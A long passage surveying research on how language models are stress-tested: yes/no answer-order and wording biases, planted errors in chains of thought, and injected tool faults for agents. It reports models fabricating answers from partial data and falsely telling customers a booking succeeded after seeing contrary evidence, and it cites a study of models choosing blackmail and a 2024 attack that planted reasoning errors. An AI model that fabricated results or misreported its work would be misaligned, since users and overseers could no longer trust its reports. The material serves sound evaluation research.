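A model that always endorses the act has a stance of 1 and a flip of 0. One that answers "no" to every question has *a* = 0 and *o* = 1, so its stance is 0 and its flip is −1.

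To split the flip further, Huang prints the options in both orders. A preference for the word "no" makes the flip negative in either order. A preference for the last option makes it negative when "no" comes last and positive when "yes" does. Averaging the two flips therefore gives the pull of the word, and half their difference gives the pull of the position:

word = (flip with "yes" first + flip with "no" first) / 2

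position = (flip with "yes" first − flip with "no" first) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the flip was −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.48 with "no" first. That gives a word pull of −0.70 towards "no" and a position pull of −0.21 towards the last option. A coherent answerer would say "yes" to exactly half of these paired questions, but with "yes" first, the model said it less than 5% of the time. These figures are rough because fewer than half of the matched sets of questions had a readable yes or no for every version.

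A model could favor "yes" as a word or as an affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang replaces the words with letters, as in "Answer with A for yes or B for no". The study varies the verb (approve or oppose), the meaning of the letters and the order in which the options are printed, which makes eight versions of each question. Averaging over the letters and the order isolates any preference for affirming, whether the question asks about approval or opposition.

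| Model, without reasoning | Flip, "yes" first | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models' biases come almost entirely from words and positions. When the options are letters, neither has a clear preference for affirming or denying.

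### How a near-zero flip can hide a bias

GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary inverted test, since its flip of −0.08 is indistinguishable from zero. But with lettered options it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, while a model that answered coherently would give it 50% of the time. It often gave the affirmative verdict both when asked whether it approved of an act and when asked whether it opposed the same act. The bias also appeared with other labels, including numbers and plus and minus signs.

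This is probably because two biases cancel out. In a yes/no question, a preference for affirming pushes Luna towards "yes". If Luna has an about equally strong bias towards the word "no", the net effect is close to zero. Printing the options in both orders doesn't help, because "yes" is still the affirmative answer.

The +0.42 comes from swapping a single verb, "approve" for "oppose". In a test reported in the supplement, Huang instead rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action. The preference for affirming shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and the flip on yes/no questions grew from −0.08 to −0.35. The hidden bias therefore depends partly on how the tester inverts the question, and Luna might pass or fail because of that choice.

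A flip can also be small because the model has already made up its mind. Huang models the endorsement rate for each version of a question as

*p* = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, *m* is the strength of the bias, and *s* is small when the model is decisive. The sign before *m* depends on which way the wording pushes.

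With *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, when the model favours neither side of a dilemma (θ = 0), the two versions give rates of σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−2) = 0.12, a gap of 76 points. When it strongly favours the act (θ = 0.8), the rates are σ(10) and σ(6), both above 99%. The bias is equally strong in both cases, but it barely changes the rates in the second.

Huang estimated θ without a yes/no question by asking models to rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 forms that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. Each model's estimated stance varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between forms, far less than the largest yes/no flips.

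Two models with small flips differed in how often they were close to undecided. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and the words still had almost no effect on its answers, so it was robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. The fitted model suggests that it was biased toward both the word "no" and the first option, and these biases work against each other when "yes" comes first. A tester should therefore include dilemmas on which the model is close to undecided, because otherwise a small flip may show only that the questions were easy for it.

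### Whether reasoning helps

In the 23-model audit, Grok 4.1 scored 0.48 without reasoning and 0.23 with it. In the 16-model audit, its score fell from 0.47 to 0.20. Reasoning helped Kimi K2 less, lowering its score from 0.39 to 0.32. It also made some cases worse, raising Grok's average score on the two military dilemmas from 0 to 0.57.

The form itself may exaggerate the benefit. It puts the decision before the explanation, so a model without a reasoning mode has to commit before it has written any reasons, while a model with one can think first. This order also means that the written reasons justify a choice already made rather than record how the model reached it.

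Huang found that reasoning often reduced one bias but left another. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's flip by 0.70. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of the position but did not clearly change the effect of the word. GPT-5.4-mini's flip rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort. Luna's preference for affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, but measuring only its flip would have missed this change because the flip stayed near −0.08 throughout.

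A model may do little or no reasoning even when reasoning is turned on. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort used no reasoning tokens in 99% of calls, and Sonnet 4.6, with a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, typically used seven. Testers should report how much reasoning a model did as well as the setting they chose.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Another remedy is to drop the fixed answers. Huang asked models what they would do and told them to state a single course of action in their own words. Two other models then classified each response as one course, the other, or no clear commitment. Both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and in those responses they always agreed on which course was chosen. The resulting stances correlated well with the acceptability ratings, typically at 0.87.

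This result is compatible with the sixteen-model audit, even though Elkins and Chun rejected model judges there as a replacement for human coders. In the audit, GPT-4o-mini matched the human label for 81% of responses and was fairly good at telling support from opposition, but it never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal. Similarly, all 159 disagreements between Huang's judges were about whether a response took a position at all. Model judges can probably be trusted to identify the direction of a clear answer, but people should check the responses that may not contain one.

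## Planting errors in the model's own reasoning

A model can make a mistake partway through its reasoning even when the question is clear. To test whether it can recover, a tester takes a chain of thought that led to a correct answer, cuts it off at a chosen point, inserts a disturbance and lets the model write the rest. The model should still reach the correct answer, so the tester collects several continuations from each cut and counts how many do.

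In 2024 researchers used planted errors as an attack, inserting subtle mistakes into earlier reasoning steps to lead four models to wrong answers. Errors can also enter the reasoning without an attacker, for example when a tool returns a false result.

### Seven disturbances

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tests nine open-weight reasoning models from the first half of 2025, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Several are "R1 distills", small models that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its much larger R1. The test uses only problems that every model had solved: 600 from mathematics olympiads, 231 from science and 326 from logic.

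In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. If the number is *N*, then 500 + *N* = 9*N* − 12, so *N* is 64. The researchers cut each model's own solution at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, applied one of seven disturbances, and sampled eight continuations. This produced about 2.9 million continuations.

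The table gives the percentage that ended correctly on the maths problems after the earliest cut, for four of the models. (These are probably shares of individual continuations, since 600 problems can't produce a figure of 99.6%.)

| Disturbance | R1 distill, 1.5B | R1 distill, 14B | EXAONE Deep, 32B | QwQ, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct next step by another model | 85.1 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
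| Wrong next step | 81.6 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| False mathematical fact | 82.9 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| Random characters in the last step | 80.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| Paragraph from Wikipedia | 73.0 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 84.7 |
| Start of reasoning on another topic | 82.5 | 91.8 | 48.7 | 96.6 |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | 79.1 | 81.3 | 99.5 | 99.1 |

Von Recum and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are generally robust. Mathematical errors barely hurt the larger models, and even the smallest scored only 3.5 points lower after a wrong step than after a correct one. The worst results came from text with no mathematical error. When the researchers inserted the start of an unrelated chain of thought into its reasoning, EXAONE Deep solved fewer than half of the problems it had already solved once.

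The wrong steps, which a general-purpose Qwen model wrote on request, may have been too mild, though. In the paper's example for the problem above, the new number equals 500 plus the original, which is 12 less than nine times the original. This step restates the problem correctly. If many of the planted errors were like it, recovering from them took no skill.

The researchers report how often at least one of the eight continuations is right, how often at least five are, and how often all eight are. They focus on the at-least-five measure, which hides occasional failures. If a disturbance made a model wrong one time in ten on every problem, the model would still get at least five of eight right on 99.5% of problems, but all eight right on only 43%.

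All seven disturbances change the chain, so it is hard to tell how much of any loss comes from the inserted text rather than from chance or from restarting the model mid-chain. For example, after the earliest cut, Phi-4-reasoning-plus was right 91.9% of the time with a correct step inserted and 93.8% with a wrong one, and its chains grew to about five times their original length in both cases. The content of the step is therefore very unlikely to have caused the growth.

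### Timing and cost

Early disturbances generally did more damage. The 14-billion-parameter R1 distill was right 81.3% of the time after a paraphrase at the 10% mark and 96.9% at the 90% mark. Many chains probably already contain the answer by the 90% mark, which leaves less to get wrong. QwQ was an exception, with accuracy falling from 84.7% to 76.5% as the Wikipedia paragraph came later in the chain.

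Recovering from the Wikipedia paragraph made chains 229% longer on average, not counting the paragraph itself. Two models' chains grew by more than 600%, while the other seven averaged 110%. A wrong step added only 9% to 32% for eight of the nine models. Some disturbances would therefore raise the bill for a customer who pays by the token, even if accuracy held up.

Von Recum and colleagues also planted up to five successive errors in the models' reasoning on the logic problems, letting the model write a paragraph of its own after each. QwQ's accuracy fell only from 99.8% with one error to 99.1% with five, while the smallest model's fell from 63% to 46%. In another experiment, one model continued another's disturbed chain of reasoning. QwQ recovered from the disturbance in 97% of the smallest model's chains. The smallest model recovered in only 67% of QwQ's chains, about the same as the 65%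 for its own. Recovery seems to depend much more on which model continues the chain than on the quality of the reasoning it is given.

### Expressed doubt

After a disturbance, models often wrote "Wait" or something similar. To measure this, von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify the next 20 sentences. In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share jumped after noise or false steps and returned to normal within about five sentences.

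Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8% of sentences in the rewritten text expressed doubt, as did 7.6% of the sentences the model wrote next. Seven of the nine models also wrote reasoning chains that were 22% to 62% shorter. According to the researchers, rewriting removes the hedges and self-checks, so the model continues in the same confident style and misses mistakes it would otherwise have caught.

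Lost content can't explain all of the harm. GPT-5.1 rated 93% of a sample of maths paraphrases as equivalent to the originals, so for the 14-billion-parameter distill, altered meaning could account for at most about seven of the 18 points separating a paraphrase from another model's correct step. But the evidence also doesn't fully establish that doubt is the cause. QwQ's chains became 44% shorter after paraphrasing, and its accuracy hardly changed. The paraphrases also read like an ordinary chatbot's worked solution, which might have prompted the distills to finish quickly in that style.

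Inserting expressions of doubt into a model's reasoning gave mixed results. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after the disturbance at the earliest cut raised the majority score by 20.5 points for unrelated openings, but by only 3 points for paraphrases and 0.9 for wrong steps. Wrong steps may have left little room for improvement because most models already recovered from them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports a related test in which inserted statements of uncertainty, written as percentages, steered four instruction-tuned open models away from wrong paths. The models' main weakness was detecting their errors while writing, but even with the error pointed out, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

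A model's internal activations can contain signs of an error even when the model expresses no doubt. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report that models rated their confidence almost the same for wrong chains of reasoning (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87). Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal activations separated wrong chains from correct ones with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers could not use that signal to repair the errors.

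### A study that found fragility

A second study suggests the opposite. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave thirteen models the first part of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. They tested five disturbances on 100 problems each and compared the results with those for an undisturbed partial solution. In one problem, Mona joins nine groups with four other players in each, and the planted error is 9 × 4 = 15. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

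| Model | Parameters | Wrong sum | Changed units | False claim about the author's view | Skipped steps | Extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | −35 | −7 | −17 | −3 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | −29 | −6 | −2 | −10 | +3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | −5 | −5 | +2 | 0 | −1 |
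| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | −3 | −7 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | −6 | −6 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Undisclosed | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Average of all 13** | | **−18.0** | **−8.6** | **−2.8** | **−2.2** | **−0.4** |

Larger models clearly cope better with wrong sums. Aravindan and Kejriwal estimate that every tenfold increase in parameters raises the share of accuracy a model keeps after a wrong sum by about 19 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for changed units and 3 or less for the other types of change. These estimates are rough because they had to guess the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The largest models' losses are also close to what chance could produce. GPT-5.2 dropped from 99 correct answers to 92, which is significant at the 5% level on its own but not after correction for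 65 comparisons.

Only the wrong sum is a straightforward test of error correction. Changing the units leaves the math correct, as when eight runs of 30 minutes become 14,400 seconds. Some questions ask only how long something takes, so an answer in seconds isn't wrong, and the researchers urge caution about this result. The extra text leaves the correct solution in place, and in the researchers' example it even reveals the answer by mentioning that Rachel is 19 in a problem that asks for her age.

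### Why the results differ

The two studies' results are more alike than their titles and conclusions. In both, the smallest models did badly and most large ones recovered. The results differ most for models of about eight billion parameters. An R1 distill built on Llama 3.1 8B was right 91.7% of the time after an early wrong step in von Recum's test, while Llama 3.1 8B itself was right only 61% of the time after a wrong sum in *Fragile Thoughts*.

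One difference is whose reasoning the researchers corrupted. Von Recum and colleagues used each model's own chain, while Aravindan and Kejriwal used the dataset's solution and presented it as work to be completed. A model might reasonably treat that solution as something it has been told to accept. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the same Llama model on the same benchmark, but they changed a number or an operator in one step of the model's own solution and made it continue. Llama 3.1 8B ended with a wrong answer only 12.4% of the time, far less than its 35-point loss with the dataset's solutions. Jia and Mu kept only problems the model had already solved, and they planted somewhat different errors, so whose reasoning was corrupted may not explain the whole gap.

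Reasoning training probably matters too. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Jia and Mu found that planted errors led Llama to a wrong answer 65.5% of the time and a 7-billion-parameter R1 distill 16.8% of the time. This comparison may overstate the distill's robustness. Jia and Mu altered the solution it writes after it has finished thinking, and the model could have copied the correct value from its earlier thinking if that was still in its context.

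Long chains also give a model more ways to recover from a planted error. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting, replacing or paraphrasing a single step had much the same effect on the outcome, apparently because reasoning models repeat themselves enough to recover the answer from other steps. A GSM8K solution, by contrast, may have only two or three lines, so one wrong line is a large part of it.

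The choice of problems favoured robustness in von Recum's study. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved every problem, so most were probably easy for the 32-billion-parameter models. Jia and Mu found that difficulty had a large effect when they planted wrong numbers in solutions by Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. Its final answer was wrong 3.9% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. The size of the numerical error changed the rate by at most four percentage points. Von Recum's high recovery rates may therefore not hold for problems near the limit of a model's ability.

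### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

The main objection to all these tests is that a model may not need its written reasoning to reach the answer. If so, a model that answers correctly may have ignored the planted error rather than noticed and corrected it.

Readers can't easily tell whether a model corrected a planted error or silently bypassed it. Jia and Mu used a second model to sort Gemma's correct continuations into those that explicitly fixed the error and those that silently bypassed it. The share labeled as silent bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded the sorting model's instructions. Two people who checked 500 continuations judged that the original instructions led the sorting model to label too many as corrections.

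In a random sample, the two people found that the error had led to a wrong answer in none of the GSM8K cases, 15% of those from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and 24% of those from BIG-Bench Hard. They always agreed on this. The automatic count for BIG-Bench Hard was 44%, partly because the software had marked some correct answers wrong. The effect of difficulty is smaller than the raw figures suggest, but it remains. The model may make little use of its written steps on easy problems and rely on them more on hard ones.

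*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) plants errors in models' reasoning. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. A 32-billion-parameter R1 distill, whose thinking began with the planted error 3 + 4 = 6, concluded in its thinking that she earns $20 but gave $18 as its final answer. Three R1 distills reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking but gave the correct final answer on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems. They explicitly corrected the error on fewer than 6%.

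Phan and colleagues infer that the models detect errors without saying so. To rule out that the models ignore the thinking and solve the problem again, the researchers hid the question, and the distills still recovered on 41% to 67% of problems. But the corrupted thinking contains the numbers from the question, including the three eggs for breakfast and the four for baking, so a model could solve the problem again without noticing that 3 + 4 = 6 is wrong. Recovery was also most common, at 67% to 80%, when the researchers ended the thinking straight after the error, as one would expect if the models were starting over. Recovery was similar on newly written problems, so the models probably had not memorised the answers.

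Other evidence shows that written reasoning does affect the answer. A paraphrase lowered accuracy in von Recum's test, which couldn't have happened if the models ignored the text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced a model's reasoning in a vehicle navigation test with a plausible but wrong version, such as one that put the target car on the left instead of the right. The model followed it, and its score fell sharply to 16.8%. This is strong evidence that the text can control a decision, although the planted text stated the decision outright and left the model little to work out.

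A tester could tell whether a model corrected a planted error or ignored the planted reasoning altogether by planting an arbitrary choice along with the error. Suppose the task is to pick any two-digit multiple of 7 and add the sum of 3 and 4 to it, and the planted reasoning is "I'll pick 35. 3 + 4 = 6." Any two-digit multiple of 7 is allowed, so there is no reason to correct the 35. A model that reads the reasoning and corrects the error answers 42. A model that follows the error answers 41. A model that ignores the reasoning picks its own multiple and might answer 21 or 28. The tester would also have to measure how often the model picks 35 on its own, and resume some chains unchanged as a baseline.

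### Planted errors and natural ones

Even a model that genuinely corrects planted errors may not correct its own mistakes. When Phan and colleagues left the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter R1 distill unaltered, it ended in a wrong answer on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and the model's final answer corrected only about one in nine of these. If a planted error is in a sum the model can do, such as 3 + 4, redoing the sum will probably fix it. But the model makes its own mistakes where its ability is weaker, so a second attempt may well go wrong in the same way.

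*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to spot and repair errors inserted into their reasoning. The models learned to repair inserted errors reliably, but not the errors they made themselves.

A model can also dismiss inserted text too easily because it would never have written that text itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied fictional scenarios in which a model may decide to blackmail someone, and added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns to discourage it. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains had little effect on average. The study then sampled many continuations from the model at the same point and kept those that expressed the same idea. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail entirely. The same method could make error tests more realistic.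 The tester would sample the next step many times, keep the samples in which the model makes a real mistake, and measure how often it recovers.

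## Breaking the tools and information a model relies on

An agent can reason correctly from a wrong database record and still give its user a wrong answer. Testers therefore alter what an agent's tools return and check whether the agent notices the error, works around it or passes it on.

### The test layer

The tester puts a small program between the agent and its tools, and the agent sends its requests to that program as if it were the tools. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* describes one called MCP-Injector, which works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It reads each request, determines whether to cause a fault, forwards or blocks the request, and records what it did. It can also delay or alter the reply to a request it forwards. The agent and the tools need no changes.

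When a tester alters only a tool's reply, the real records stay correct. The agent can discover the error by checking another source, and the tester still knows the right answer. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, leaves the source data unchanged in this way.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to move their booking to the cheapest flight on Friday. The tester could cause any of these faults:

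| Fault | What happens | Error message? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The flight search does not respond in time | Yes |
| Missing tool | The booking tool is no longer available | Yes |
| Renamed field | The booking tool rejects "passenger" because it now expects "traveller" | Yes |
| Partial result | The search returns 10 of Friday's 25 flights, with no sign that any are missing | No |
| Plausible wrong value | A $310 fare appears as $240 | No |
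| False report of success | The booking tool returns "success" but changes nothing | No |

MCP-Injector classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public tool projects to choose a realistic mix of faults. In that mix, 71% of faults produce an error message, 19% return wrong or unusable content, and the rest are delays or missing replies. Silent faults are probably more common in practice, because people can only report the faults they notice.

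### Announced and silent faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared faults that produce an error message with faults that don't. The study used 24 tasks from an existing benchmark in which agents book travel, trade shares or manage files in simulated environments. It tested six models in three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. All six were well behind the best models when the study appeared in October 2026.

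Each model attempted each task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a wrong value. The test layer created wrong values by changing a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. The two Claude models then repeated all their trials with an extra instruction, which brought the total to 1,920. In 226 trials the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool, so the analysis covers the other 1,694.

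A separate model read the affected call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model wasn't told which trials contained faults, and its judgments matched a human's on 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

| Condition | Agent noticed a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
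| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a silent fault. The second figure overstates how often they caught the fault, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the call had worked. If they reported unrelated problems equally often in the silent-fault trials, the wrong value prompted a report in only about 44% of the trials that would not otherwise have had one, calculated as (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8).

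*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap in five agents, which passed about 92% of tests in which a tool call failed but only about 48% of those in which a tool returned bad data.

Some wrong values may have been impossible to catch. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is obviously wrong, but a share price that is 30% too high may look normal. In Kraishan's study, 42% of the faults occurred in the first two steps, when the agent had seen little that could contradict the wrong values. It is therefore unfair to expect agents to notice every silent fault.

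Telling the Claude models to check every result did not help. They noticed 60.6% of silent faults without the instruction and 59.6% with it. A compulsory check worked better in *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), which tested agents on 31 maths problems. When tools silently returned wrong results, accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4%, and making the agent reconsider each result restored it to 100%. However, an agent can redo a calculation but cannot work out facts such as today's share price through reasoning alone.

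In Kraishan's study, reasoning models recovered 2.4 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They detected problems 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. The judge also credited only what an agent wrote, so it may have missed problems that a reasoning model detected but didn't mention.

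### Why 63.3% is the baseline

Kraishan counts an agent as recovered if the bookings, files and other records end up exactly as they did in a fault-free run by the same model. By this measure, 59.6% of runs recovered from a timeout, but two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. The timeout therefore lowered the match rate by less than four points. That drop could be due to chance, as could the drops for renamed parameters and wrong values. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

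Suppose an agent reaches the right final state in 80% of runs, and each failure ends in a different wrong state. Two runs then match only if both are right, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. If a fault lowers the success rate to 50%, runs with the fault match fault-free runs 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time, about the same as Kraishan's figure for missing tools. Across models, the real baseline ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking to 41.7% for three of the others.

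An agent can also count as recovered after giving a wrong answer. If it reads a wrong fuel level and repeats it to the user, no record changes, so the final state still matches. This helps explain why wrong values barely affected recovery even though agents missed 41% of them.

The low figure for missing tools is hard to blame on the agents, because Kraishan removed tools that the reference solution uses. Without them, some tasks may have had no way to reach the same final state.

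### How much damage faults do

Estimates of the damage range from almost none to more than half of an agent's score, largely because the faults differ so much.

Aayush Gupta's ReliabilityBench found little damage from individual faults. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in 1,280 attempts at scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. Rewording the tasks produced the headline result, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%. When agents faced one kind of fault at a time, they succeeded in 98.75% of attempts with timeouts and 93.75% with rate limits, where a tool refuses calls that come too quickly. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but each figure comes from 80 attempts, so the difference is between one failure and five, which could easily be chance. The test layer disturbed fewer than one call in five, and a simple retry could fix either fault.

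MCP-Injector reduced performance far more. Two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, attempted 25 tasks using three agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's cycle of model replies and tool calls. Over 1,350 runs, faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Of these faults, 91% were permanent, so retrying rarely helped.

The larger model was no more fault-tolerant than the smaller one. Both kept about the same share of their fault-free scores, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for the larger model. With faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of tasks and the smaller one finished 95.6%. That gap could be chance, and about half of it existed without faults.

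The damage also depended on whether the model could do the task without the tool. Scores fell by 19% on a unit-conversion task and by 97% on one that needed live data about video games. In one run with faults, the larger model did every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. It could not recall live data, so part of the average fall reflects missing information rather than poor reasoning.

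AgentChaos (2026), a toolkit by Tan, Sun and colleagues, alters the model's own replies before they reach the agent's software. The researchers tested it on five agent systems and four models, with 65 fault configurations. In the worst of many combinations, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by 50 percentage points. Cut-off and empty replies did more damage than the most severe faults because they spread through the system without triggering an alert.

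### Fabricated answers

An agent that reports a failure does less harm than one that invents a result. Kaynar and colleagues measured how often each happened in 2,100 runs by four agents, using real files and databases and a local web server. The agents gave a correct answer in 45.6% of runs, reported a failure in 37.1% and fabricated an answer in 17.3%. Fabrication ranged from 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

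Partial results were the most dangerous fault, with fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Calling this answer "fabricated" is harsh, since the agent correctly added the rows it received and got no error message. When a tool denied permission, agents fabricated answers in 15.3% of runs and honestly reported the failure in 78.1%.

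Kaynar and colleagues disturbed the same call in three ways to test whether the content of the reply caused the difference. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. Because everything else stayed the same, this is good evidence that plausible but incomplete data causes fabrication.

Instructing the agent never to invent data lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. The instruction did not help with partial results, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't detect the missing rows has no basis for identifying its answer as invented.

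Kaynar and colleagues found that stopping the agents from writing out any reasoning raised fabrication to 25.6% and left the share of correct answers almost unchanged. Kraishan found that reasoning models recovered no better than ordinary models, but those ordinary models could still write some reasoning between tool calls. Some reasoning may therefore help agents catch bad data even if a longer thinking phase adds nothing.

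Recovery rates also depend on what the tester allows the agents to do. At first, the agents could not change the permissions on a locked file. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek V4's success with locked files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. In a real company, unlocking the file might be a sensible repair or a breach of the agent's authority, so the tester has to decide in advance which it is.

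### Whether the agent had seen the evidence

An agent can be blamed for ignoring contrary evidence only if it saw that evidence before acting. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an airline booking. A customer asks an agent to change a flight, and the booking tool returns "success" even though the test layer has blocked the change. The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation.

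In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed before looking up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight, and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. The message is false both times, but the agent ignores the evidence only in the second run.

He and colleagues call the step at which valid contrary evidence reaches the agent *T_E*, and the step at which it first uses the affected fact *T_S*. An agent that adopts the error has ignored evidence only if

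*T_E* < *T_S*.

If the agent never sees the evidence, *T_E* is infinite. To be valid, the evidence must concern the same reservation, come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty reply, and contradict that reply given what the agent knows. The test layer must also not have altered the evidence.

The main analysis of this fault covers 141 runs by five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.

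| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Adopted the error |
|---|---|---|
| Before relying on the "success" | 57 | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| **Total** | **141** | **101** |

Agents adopted the error in 72% of all runs, but in only 30% of the runs where they saw the evidence in time. In 44 runs, agents adopted the error and eventually saw the evidence, but they saw it in time in only 17 of those.

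A model's overall rate can therefore be misleading. DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the error in all 30 of its runs, but it never looked up the reservation, so its 100% rate doesn't show that it ignores evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and made the false claim only once.

Not checking can be a fault too, especially when a mistake would be serious. But a tool's report of success is normally good reason to believe it worked. Whether an agent checks also depends partly on the interface. He and colleagues removed a cue that led agents to look up the reservation again. Agents then looked it up in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and adopted the error in all 115, up from 76.

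Another fault in SSCBench tests reasoning better. The test layer moved a customer's return flight to a date before the outbound flight, and the agent used the impossible return date in all 149 runs. The same reply showed both dates every time, so the timing of a lookup cannot explain the mistake.

Correcting an error later is different from avoiding it. In 26 of the 27 booking runs where the evidence came too late, the agent no longer stood by its claim at the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had seen the evidence in time and still made the claim, it stood by the claim at the end. He and colleagues also distinguish revising a claim from repairing its effects, because an agent can withdraw a false message and still leave the customer on the wrong flight.

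Working out this timing is laborious. A model judge given the details of the fault found the exact step where the agent first relied on it in only 49% of cases.

### Telling reasoning from software

A fault tests reasoning only if it leaves the model with enough information to respond well. One way to check this is to ask the same questions without the tool. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), some models answered 85% to 94% of questions correctly on their own. When a tool returned a corrupted answer, they adopted it on 49% to 60% of the questions they had got right. These models had enough information to doubt the corrupted answer, although trusting a tool over memory is often sensible.

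The tester can also keep the model and change the software around it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied the effect of how software presents an error to the model. If the agent cannot fix an error, such as a refusal of access, it should stop and tell the user. Llama 3.3 70B did so 95% of the time when the error stayed in the tool's reply. When the software deleted the failed call and added a note about it to an earlier message, the rate fell to 2%. When the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message, the rate was 100%. Both times the note told the model to inform the user, so the difference came from the note's position and the deletion of the failed call.

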